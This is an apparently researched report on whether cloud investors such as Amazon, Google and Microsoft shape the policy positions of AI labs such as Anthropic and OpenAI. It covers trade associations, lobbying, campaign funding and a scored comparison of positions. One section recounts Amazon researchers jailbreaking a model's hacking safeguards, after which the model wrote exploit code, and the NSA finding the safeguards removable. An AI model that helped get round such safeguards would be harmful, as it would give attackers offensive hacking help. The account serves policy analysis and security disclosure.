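A partner that held back chips would also lose cloud revenue. Sean points out that Anthropic's minimum payments fall due only as the partner delivers the capacity, so the partner would delay its own income. Microsoft depends on OpenAI in much the same way. In January 2026 it told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts.

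A hyperscaler in this position has reason to defer to the lab, for example by staying quiet about a bill the lab supports. Deference could explain some of the partners' silences, but so could indifference or a preference for private lobbying. No known document shows a hyperscaler changing its position to please a lab.

### Whether several suppliers make a lab more independent

Having several suppliers should make it safer for a lab to disagree with one of them. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and the prospectus calls this capacity "a single, fungible pool", which means Anthropic can move work between them. Besides its three partners, Anthropic has equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161.2 billion and can rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Rijo.

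Some of these suppliers are connected. Broadcom helps make Google's TPUs, so Google may have designed much of the leased equipment. Together, the Broadcom leases and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google come to $282.5 billion, nearly twice what Anthropic has promised Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic would probably find it easier to replace part of Amazon's or Microsoft's capacity than to do without Google's technology. SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic by building its own models.

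Anthropic's record fits the idea that having several suppliers makes it easier for a lab to disagree with its investors. It opposed Google on the AI Diffusion Rule while it could also train on Amazon's chips. OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone until early 2025 and agreed with it on licensing. But OpenAI cut off API users in China in July 2024 while Microsoft kept serving eligible customers there, so relying on a single supplier did not prevent every disagreement. With only two labs to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of suppliers from the effects of the labs' many other differences.

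Having a second supplier also gives Anthropic little protection when all the suppliers want the same policy. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly all lobbied for the moratorium on state AI laws, so Anthropic could not have escaped pressure from one by moving to another. Anthropic still opposed the moratorium. It may have cared enough about the issue to accept the risk, or it may have judged that no partner would endanger such a large contract over a lobbying dispute.

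## Trade associations, campaign money and joint letters

No known contract gives a partner a say in a lab's policy positions. But labs and partners belong to some of the same trade associations, which lobby for many companies and can oppose a bill while their members take no public position on it.

### How an association takes a position

A trade association collects dues from companies and lobbies on their behalf. Its staff typically draft a position, the members' policy staff comment on it, and the association signs the final letter in its own name. Each association decides how much agreement it needs from its members.

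The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 members, including chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier labs. In September 2026 it described its opposition to three chip bills as the "broad consensus position" of its members, although Anthropic, then a member, supported all three. The chief legal officers of Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's executive council. Amazon and Google were also among the first funders of the Chamber of Progress, which a former Google policy chief founded, but Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that funders would not sit on its board or vote on its policies. Funders can still stop paying, so the group has reason to keep them fairly happy.

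A trade association can attack a bill without drawing attention to any one member. If a governor is considering both an AI safety bill and a tax break for data centres, a hyperscaler that attacks the bill in its own name might put the tax break at risk. *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), by Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, repeats *Wired*'s description of TechNet as a "political shield".

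A company may also stay silent because it doesn't care about the bill, or because its cloud and AI divisions disagree about it. Microsoft says in its rules on political activity that joining a group "does not and should not imply our endorsement" of all its positions. It reviews its memberships every year and refuses to support groups that spend much of their resources working against its direct business interests. Its continued membership therefore suggests that it finds a group's overall record acceptable, but not that it agrees with the group on a particular bill.

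### Who belongs to which association

The table also covers the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); NetChoice; BSA, which represents business software companies; and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers set up to work on safety research and shared practices. Each year is the date of the evidence, and "unclear" means that no reliable membership information was found.

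| Body | Microsoft | OpenAI | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Not on its own list, 2024 | Unclear | Member, 2024 | Member, 2025 | Unclear |
| NetChoice | Not on its own list, 2024 | Unclear | Member, 2024 | Member, 2025 | Unclear |
| BSA | Member, 2026 | Member, 2026 | Not a member, 2026 | Not a member, 2026 | Not a member, 2026 |
| ITI | Member, 2024 | Member, 2026 | Member, 2026 | Member, 2026 | Left in September 2026 |
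| TechNet | Not on its own list, 2024 | Member, joining date unclear | Member, 2026 | Member, 2025 | Unclear |
| Chamber of Progress | Not on its own list, 2024 | Unclear | Founding funder, 2021 | Funder, 2025 | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2023 | Joined in 2024 | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2023 |

The Google column relies mostly on Google's own list of the groups that its US policy team funds. Microsoft's entries are less certain because its list for fiscal year 2024 covers only dues that its government affairs team paid. The list omits BSA, although BSA (2026) names Microsoft as a member. Another department may pay dues to BSA, and perhaps to other groups.

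BSA is the only one of the seven that includes OpenAI and Microsoft but not Amazon, Google or Anthropic, which makes it a possible channel between the two. OpenAI joined in July 2024 (BSA, 2024), the same month that Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Nothing links the two events, but BSA gave the two companies' policy staff a new place to meet just as the companies stopped meeting through the board.

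BSA's July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee was closer to Microsoft's commercial interest than to OpenAI's. BSA asked for federal preemption of state laws on both the development and the use of AI, whereas the preemption in the Great American AI Act, which OpenAI welcomed that month, covered only development. Preempting state laws on use would help Microsoft, but also SAP, Salesforce and many other BSA members, so the request cannot be attributed to Microsoft.

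### New York's RAISE Act

The campaign against New York's AI safety bill shows how hard it is to attribute a trade association's position to a particular member. Before the legislature voted, nine signatories wrote to its leaders to oppose the bill. The letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected to annual independent audits and to holding developers responsible for misuse by others, which it compared to blaming a carmaker for every accident on the road. The signatories included CCIA, NetChoice, BSA and the Chamber of Progress, but no AI company.

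The legislature passed the bill anyway, and three groups then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul:

- On 17 June 2025 CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto it, arguing that it would punish developers for uses they could neither predict nor control.
- On the same day NetChoice sent its own request. Its policy director, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, wrote that the bill would "misplace liability on developers" and add to a patchwork of state rules.
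- A day later Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York technology companies, warned that the bill would squander the state's position as a leader in AI.

The Future of Life Institute lists the opposition of CCIA and Tech:NYC under Google because both groups have ties to the company. Google funded both in 2025, but no statement on the bill from Google itself turned up. Microsoft also paid dues to Tech:NYC in fiscal 2024, and Meta helped found it, so by the same reasoning Tech:NYC's opposition would also be listed under Microsoft and Meta.

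There is better evidence that CCIA's position matched Google's views. Google told the federal government in March 2025 that developers should not be responsible for misuse by others, and CCIA made the same argument about New York in June. Google therefore probably agreed with at least that part of CCIA's case, but it is unknown whether Google asked CCIA to make it.

Funding alone proves much less. Google's list includes seven of the eight organisations that signed the joint letter, all but BSA. The ninth signatory was an individual whose employer, the Abundance Institute, is also on the list. This overlap is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign because the list has hundreds of entries, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Brookings. Google also funds both American Compass, a conservative group that supported the chip bills, and ITI, which tried to stop them.

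Jack Clark's early worries about the bill's breadth overlapped with the associations' complaints, but Anthropic, speaking for itself, supported the amended version that Hochul signed in December. Tech:NYC (2025), an association that Google and Microsoft had funded, also welcomed the amended law and called its alignment with California's a "positive step". Anthropic and Tech:NYC ended up with similar views mainly because New York weakened the bill.

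OpenAI also supported the amended act, although BSA had opposed the original. In 2026 OpenAI went further and endorsed an annual audit requirement in Illinois. BSA had signed a letter opposing such a requirement in New York. OpenAI's membership of BSA alongside Microsoft did not commit it to the association's position.

### Anthropic's departure from ITI

ITI had criticised chip legislation for at least a year before Anthropic left. In September 2025 ITI (2025) warned Congress that the Remote Access Security Act could harm American competitiveness and asked for narrower wording. None of the five companies has a known position on that bill, so ITI's letter is the closest thing to one. The bill would put controls on cloud rental, so ITI's objection fits the hyperscalers' commercial interest better than the labs'.

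In June 2026 ITI also argued against the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf that compulsory tracking would look like US government control over American technology. He pointed out that the EU was already worried about an American "kill switch". He also wanted Congress to leave the details of export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security instead of fixing them in law for years.

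Anthropic wanted the opposite. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei met senators in February to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. The senators were working on a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress time to review certain chip exports before the Commerce Department could approve them. By late summer the act was in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

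ITI asked Congress to remove all three, and Anthropic resigned, as Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported on 8 September. Google and OpenAI stayed. Members usually let such letters pass, and by resigning Anthropic lost a useful ally. In March, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ITI had written to express concern. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) listed Amazon and OpenAI among ITI's members at the time. CCIA, BSA and TechNet also joined a letter to the White House warning that designating any American company in this way would have unintended consequences (CCIA, 2026).

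The resignation is good evidence that membership did not control Anthropic's position on chips, but it is less informative about Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Senate version of the OVERWATCH bill a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft had supported publicly in 2025 and Amazon reportedly in private. If ITI spoke for Microsoft and Amazon in 2026, they had become less willing to restrict sales to China. They might also have liked the GAIN AI Act mainly because it gave American buyers priority and exempted data centres abroad, and seen less to gain from the newer bill. Or they may have disagreed with ITI and kept quiet.

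### What lobbying disclosures leave out

American law requires companies to file quarterly reports on how much they spent on federal lobbying and which issues they lobbied on. Microsoft spent $2.39 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a website that republishes data from official filings. No matching 2026 totals turned up for Amazon, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, but both probably spend more now. The campaign group Issue One put the combined spending of OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft at $50 million for the first nine months of 2025, as Tolomia reported, but that total does not show how much each company spent.

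The main weakness of these reports is their vagueness, as Microsoft's filing shows. Its issues include "licensing, competition, trade, and government procurement" and "policy issues in cloud computing". "Licensing" more likely refers to software licences than AI licences, since it is listed with procurement. "Cloud computing" could mean customer checks on foreign users or the rules for selling storage to the Navy. Companies do not have to report which side they took on an issue or how much of the total they spent on it.

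The totals can also be misleading, because a fall in disclosed spending may reflect a change in accounting as well as a loss of interest. Google reported spending more than $21 million on lobbying in 2018, the most of any American company, and its figure then fell by two-thirds in two years. Google had dismissed several lobbying firms, but Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that it had also used a legal strategy that kept its executives' lobbying out of the reported total.

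Microsoft paid the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) between $100,000 and $499,000 in dues in fiscal 2024, of which $81,375 counted as non-deductible spending, the category that covers lobbying. Microsoft spends about 30 times that non-deductible amount on its own lobbying in a single quarter, so it does not rely on ITI for access to officials. ITI offers it the combined influence of 80 companies and letters sent under ITI's name instead of Microsoft's.

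### Campaign money

The labs' campaign money is easier to interpret, because the recipients openly take sides on AI regulation. Much of it goes to super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited donations and spend them on advertising but cannot give them to candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, unlike certain nonprofits that can also spend money on politics.

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Fortune (2025) reported its launch in August 2025, with a planned $100 million and the backing of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Almost all of this came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who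 gave $12.5 million each; OpenAI is not among the top donors.

The Brockmans' gifts were personal, so they are not direct evidence of OpenAI's position, though voters and politicians may see little difference because Brockman is the company's president. The gifts also make him a backer of Leading the Future alongside the two investors who signed the 2024 statement with Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. Microsoft itself is not known to have given the group anything.

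Public First Action, on the other side, is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has links to three super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million of company money in early 2026. A spokesman for the group said it could use the money only to educate the public about AI policy. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still the group's only disclosed donor in April. By the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, which makes Anthropic's share at that point no more than a quarter. Fast Company Middle East reported that Anthropic announced another $20 million in July.

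Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own to a linked super PAC, Public First PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) also counted more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That money apparently went to the same side, so some of Brockman's OpenAI colleagues were funding opposition to candidates he supported.

| Giver | Leading the Future | Public First Action and linked groups |
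|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as a company | None found | None found |
| OpenAI's president and his wife | $25 million, to March 2026 | None found |
| Anthropic, as a company | None found | $20 million given; $20 million more announced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's chief executive | None found | $1 million |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as companies | None found | None found |

The last row needs some caution because neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, a nonprofit that Citation Needed lists as part of the Leading the Future network, has to name its donors. Microsoft publishes its election spending twice a year, bars trade associations from using its dues for campaign advertising, and runs a separate committee that employees and shareholders can fund. For Amazon and Google, the only evidence is the absence of a known gift.

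If the hyperscalers did stay out, it was a sensible choice, because they sell to governments run by both parties and each has a financial interest in at least one lab. A large gift from Amazon to Leading the Future would have set the company against Anthropic's executives and employees, who were donating to super PACs linked to Public First Action.

### Labs and partners acting together

The labs and their partners have made broad commitments when acting jointly. Anthropic, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and eleven other companies launched the Trusted Tech Alliance at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Its members promised to follow common principles on transparency, security and data protection, according to Business Standard (2026). OpenAI was not among the founders. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to foreign customers who worry about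 depending on American technology, so they had a shared commercial reason to join despite any differences over regulation at home.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, deals more directly with AI rules. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. These three companies could sign without changing their positions, since they had all already accepted some form of testing. Google did not sign, even though Demis Hassabis had called for a global watchdog four months earlier. It is unclear whether Amazon signed.

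A different group of companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Axios described Anthropic as the only major company that did not sign it directly. This implies that OpenAI signed alongside the hyperscalers, though it had warned about such models in July. If so, OpenAI was closer to Microsoft on open models than those warnings suggested.

### OpenAI's approach to EU regulators

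Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had also complained to EU competition officials about its difficulties in competing with large, established companies, including Google, Apple and its own partner, Microsoft. OpenAI urged the officials to stop large platforms from locking in their customers.

This was a meeting, not a formal complaint, and Microsoft was one of several companies discussed. But it took place in September, when OpenAI still needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. A lab that felt unable to cross its partner would have avoided the subject or left Microsoft out. The meeting might also have helped OpenAI in the negotiations, since its executives had reportedly already discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Competition law is separate from licensing, customer checks, export controls and liability, and a lab may find it easier to confront a partner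 over the terms of their own relationship than over a bill affecting the whole industry.

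## Amazon's warning to the government about Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon's Andy Jassy warned the US government about a weakness in one of Anthropic's models, nine months after OpenAI complained about Microsoft to EU officials. The next day the government restricted that model and a related one, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. No other known contact between a partner and a government has affected a lab so directly.

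### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block requests that could help a hacker.

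That week Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models.

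The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The agency replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's safeguards, as WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). Senior officials met on Friday morning and then called Dario Amodei. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model.

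Export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the US, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-American employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

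Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department what analysis it had done before imposing the controls, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

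### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but denied that this gave an attacker anything new. On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. Every other model Anthropic later tested on the same material could write the same exploit code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from them.

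Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several outside experts also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, considered the information in the report far from dangerous, according to GeekWire, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that described the ability as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

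The government published no technical evidence. David Sacks rejected the claim that the jailbreak was simple or unimportant, and a White House official said the NSA's review had given the administration "proof". The NSA and Anthropic may have been answering different questions. The agency was reportedly asked whether someone could get round the safeguards, while Anthropic tested how much an attacker would gain by doing so.

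Officials may also have had information that they did not share. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the weakness is the more convincing one. But Anthropic had spent months warning about the dangers of this class of model, so officials' strong reaction to a flaw in the safeguards is not surprising.

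### How much notice Anthropic had

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. But officials told Politico for *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw it.

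These versions overlap more than they seem to. The letter arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call. That left time for long conversations, and it means the government did not act as soon as its deadline passed. The versions mainly disagree about whether Anthropic had a choice. Officials described a request to work together, while a person close to the company described an ultimatum.

If the account from Amazon's side is accurate, Anthropic learned about the jailbreak before the government did and could have begun work on a fix. But it had little reason to expect the order because, according to Axios' source, it had told the government several times that Fable 5 would launch on 9 June, and the government had not objected.

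### Whether Amazon asked for a restriction

No known account reports that Jassy asked the government to restrict the models. Amazon has not confirmed the conversations. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details.

People familiar with Amazon's side gave reporters two accounts of how the subject came up. Politico's source said Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback, whereas Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else. Both accounts could be true if the request was the officials' suggestion that Jassy call Bessent. Both also make Amazon's role look routine, which is convenient for Amazon because it had just helped to shut down a product it partly owned. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the White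 House had asked.

Amazon CEO Andy Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a source cited in a Reuters report published by GDN Online. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The companies' names are not public, so it is unclear whether any of them was another Anthropic partner or a rival lab.

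Some officials had wanted to act before any of these calls. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The administration considered export controls but held off when Anthropic withdrew the company's access, according to Duncan. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

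The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Slashdot (2026), reported that Jassy's conversations prompted the order. Those conversations probably determined its timing. But the officials he warned already distrusted Anthropic, and the same finding about another company's model might have led only to a software update.

### Why Amazon might have gone to the government

The simplest explanation is that Amazon thought it had a duty to report a security risk. Amazon told Anthropic first, which fits this explanation, as does Jassy's remark about other labs' models. But the usual practice is to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw, as Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Jassy spoke to Bessent two days after the launch, before Anthropic had fixed anything.

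Amazon might also have been protecting itself. It runs servers for banks and governments, and hackers who misused Fable 5 could have attacked those customers. It also sold Claude through AWS, so it could have been blamed for an attack that used a model it supplied. The only direct support for this explanation is that Amazon's statement mentioned its many public and private customers. If Amazon had been worried mainly about its own exposure, it might have started by suspending Fable 5 on its own cloud, but none of the accounts describes it doing that.

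Some analysts suspected rivalry instead. Dion Hinchcliffe of the research firm Futurum Group told Roytburg that Amazon was falling behind in building frontier models and would not suffer much if the leader had a setback. Amazon also sells other developers' models and owns part of OpenAI. But harming Anthropic put Amazon's stake in the company at risk, and that stake produced most of Amazon's $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the quarter, according to Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026). The shutdown also took Fable 5 away from Amazon's cloud customers. And drawing attention to every lab's models could lead to restrictions on OpenAI's models or Amazon's own, so it would be an odd way to gain an advantage over just one lab.

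It is also possible that nobody at Amazon intended the result. The government had never used export controls in this way, so Jassy had no earlier case to help him predict its response. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he expected the controls, though he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration. They add that Amazon stayed out of the negotiations that followed. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with Amazon to review the report, which would be surprising if it believed its investor had set out to hurt it.

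These motives can coexist. A real security concern followed by an unexpectedly severe response fits the known facts best. The case for rivalry depends on what Amazon could have gained, not on anything it is known to have said or done. But the evidence for Amazon's good faith is also limited, because much of it comes from people close to the company.

### A direct approach to officials as a channel

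Amazon did not need special access to find the weakness, because Fable 5 was a public product and an independent security company could have run similar tests. But few security companies have a chief executive who can reach the treasury secretary the same day. The partnership may also have made the warning more believable, because Amazon, as an investor, stood to lose money from it. Sacks described the source of the finding as a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted.

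A warning to the government can affect a lab without persuading it of anything. On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and said it had already stated this view publicly. It objected to how the government had used its power in this case. On 30 June it again asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

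Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research. Some of this extended work that had been going on for nearly two years, so the order sped up a change that was already under way. The new filter that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

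The effects may have reached other labs. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, and officials soon asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Commerce had relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems.

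Anthropic came closest to changing its position in October, when it reportedly opposed the injunction power in the Senate draft. That opposition is hard to reconcile with what it wrote in June.

In its June statement, Amazon took no view on what powers the government should have. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft then joined it in drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale takes account of how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on new ability. Helping to draft the scale does not commit Amazon or Google to any view on when the government should block a model, and it is unclear whether either later took one.

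It is also unclear whether Amazon and Anthropic changed any contract because of the episode, but Anthropic's long-term commitment to buy computing power from Amazon was still in place in November.

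## Whether the partnerships explain the shared positions

Amazon's warning in June 2026 changed what Anthropic could sell but did not bring the two companies' policies closer. Checking whether other positions converged requires comparing them across companies and years, and even a crude score is better for this than an impression.

### A measure of distance

Each company gets a score on each question. It is +2 if the company clearly supports a rule, +1 if it supports a weaker version, 0 if it states a mixed view, −1 if it objects to part of the rule and −2 if it opposes the rule outright. The distance between a lab and its partner is

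d = |lab's score − partner's score|

and runs from 0 to 4. The pair has converged if d is smaller at the later date. It also matters who moved, because a partner that moved towards a lab is no evidence that the lab gave in.

On whether a developer should need government permission to release a frontier model, OpenAI and Microsoft both score +2, a distance of 0, because both called for licensing in May 2023. Not everyone in the industry agreed. *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that at a closed Senate forum that September, Sam Altman still wanted licensing while IBM's chief executive said it would stifle innovation.

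By the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted something weaker. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposed a national framework. Its main requirement was that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. In July, Microsoft's Brad Smith called for assessment under clear rules. Both positions score +1, so the distance between the two companies is still 0.

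Microsoft and OpenAI started with the same score and each moved one point in the same direction, so their positions did not converge. The measure does not rule out that Microsoft influenced OpenAI before May 2023, when neither company had a public position to score.

It also leaves out what happened in between. In 2025 Altman called compulsory approval "disastrous", which scores −2, while Microsoft said nothing that can be scored, so the two could have been four points apart that year.

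### The other pairs

The table gives the lab's score first, then the distance in brackets. A blank means that no public position was found or, for some liability questions, that nobody looked for one.

| Question | OpenAI and Microsoft | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission before release | 2023: +2, +2 (0). 2026: +1, +1 (0) | 2023: +1, −1 (2). 2026: +2, +1 (1) | 2023: +1, blank. 2026: +2, blank |
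| Customer checks by cloud providers | 2023: blank, +2. 2024: blank, +1 | 2023: blank, blank. 2024: −1, blank | 2023: blank, blank. 2024: −1, blank |
| Caps on chips for friendly countries | Early 2025: −1, −1 (0). No later date | Early 2025: +2, −1 (3). No later date | Early 2025: +2, blank. No later date |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Late 2025: blank, +2. January 2026: blank, blank | Late 2025: +2, blank. January 2026: +2, blank | Late 2025: +2, blank. January 2026: +2, blank |
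| Liability shield for developers | 2025: +2, blank. 2026: −1, blank | 2025: blank, +1. 2026: −2, blank | 2025: blank, blank. 2026: −2, blank |
| Federal preemption | 2025: +2, blank. 2026: +2, blank | 2025: −1, +2 (3). 2026: −1, blank | 2025: −1, blank. 2026: −1, blank |

Only two of the 18 comparisons have all four scores, and both are about licensing, so an average for the whole table would cover only licensing. Scoring silence as 0 would be worse, because Amazon would appear to have moved away from Anthropic on licensing, from a distance of 1 to 2, even though Amazon had said nothing.

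Anthropic and Google are the only pair that converged, and that result depends on one disputed score. Google gets +1 for 2026 because Demis Hassabis proposed a global watchdog. If Hassabis was speaking only for Google DeepMind and the rest of the company still held its 2023 view, Google's score is −1, the distance grows from 2 to 3 and the pair has diverged. The third option, probably the most accurate, is to treat the rest of the company's view as unknown and leave the score blank, which gives no result for the pair.

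Private lobbying causes the same problem. Incompas, a trade body, campaigned in 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws on behalf of members that included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, none of which would comment on it, according to AppleInsider. If that campaign counts as Microsoft's position, Microsoft scores +2 on preemption, the same as OpenAI. It scores about −1, three points from OpenAI, if its position is instead taken from the public warning by its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, against opposing regulation. BSA's letter of July 2026 could justify a +2 for the later date. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore either never differed or converged by three points, more than any other pair, depending on whether Incompas or Horvitz is taken to represent Microsoft's earlier position.

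Comparing positions on two different rules can also make companies falsely appear to have moved closer together. Anthropic was three points from Microsoft on the chip caps early in 2025 and agreed with it on the GAIN AI Act that autumn, but the bill did not deal with the caps.

### Why investors might matter

There is good evidence from other industries that investors change what companies do in politics. In *Investing in influence* (2025), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied American companies' political action committees, which give money to candidates. After an institutional investor bought more than 1 percent of a company, the company's committee became 31 percent more likely to give to a politician whom the investor's committee supported. A probability of 10 percent, for instance, would become about 13 percent.

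Investors might have bought into companies whose politics were already changing. To account for this, Bertrand and colleagues looked separately at funds that had bought shares only because a company had joined a stock index such as the S&P 500, and they still found the effect.

They also checked whether the companies or the investors had changed their giving. For each one, they used cosine similarity to compare how it spread its donations across congressional districts in one election cycle and the next. The measure is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the two sets of districts do not overlap. A donor that gives $60,000 in one district and $80,000 in another, then swaps the amounts, scores 0.96. Around the time of a purchase, similarity fell more for the companies than for the investors, so it was mainly the companies that adjusted.

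The study attributes the effect to investors' votes. Companies followed their investors more closely when managers faced contentious shareholder proposals and might need support, and more closely still once an investor's employee had joined the board. Amazon and Google each own far more than 1 percent of Anthropic, so on size alone the effect should be large, but no partner is known to have that kind of power over a lab's board.

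Donations also differ from positions on a bill. The companies in the study shifted their giving away from politicians who mattered to their business, which suggests they were accommodating the investor's political views. A lab that gave way on chip exports would be giving up something it cares about much more than donations. This report found no comparable study of companies linked by supply contracts, which is largely how the labs depend on their partners.

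### What the labs did after each deal

If a partnership changed a lab's position, the lab should have moved towards that partner's position after the deal. Most of the deals can't be tested this way because the partner has no scored position, but three provide some evidence.

In the eight months after Amazon's November 2024 investment, Anthropic defended chip caps that Google disliked and opposed the moratorium that Amazon reportedly wanted.

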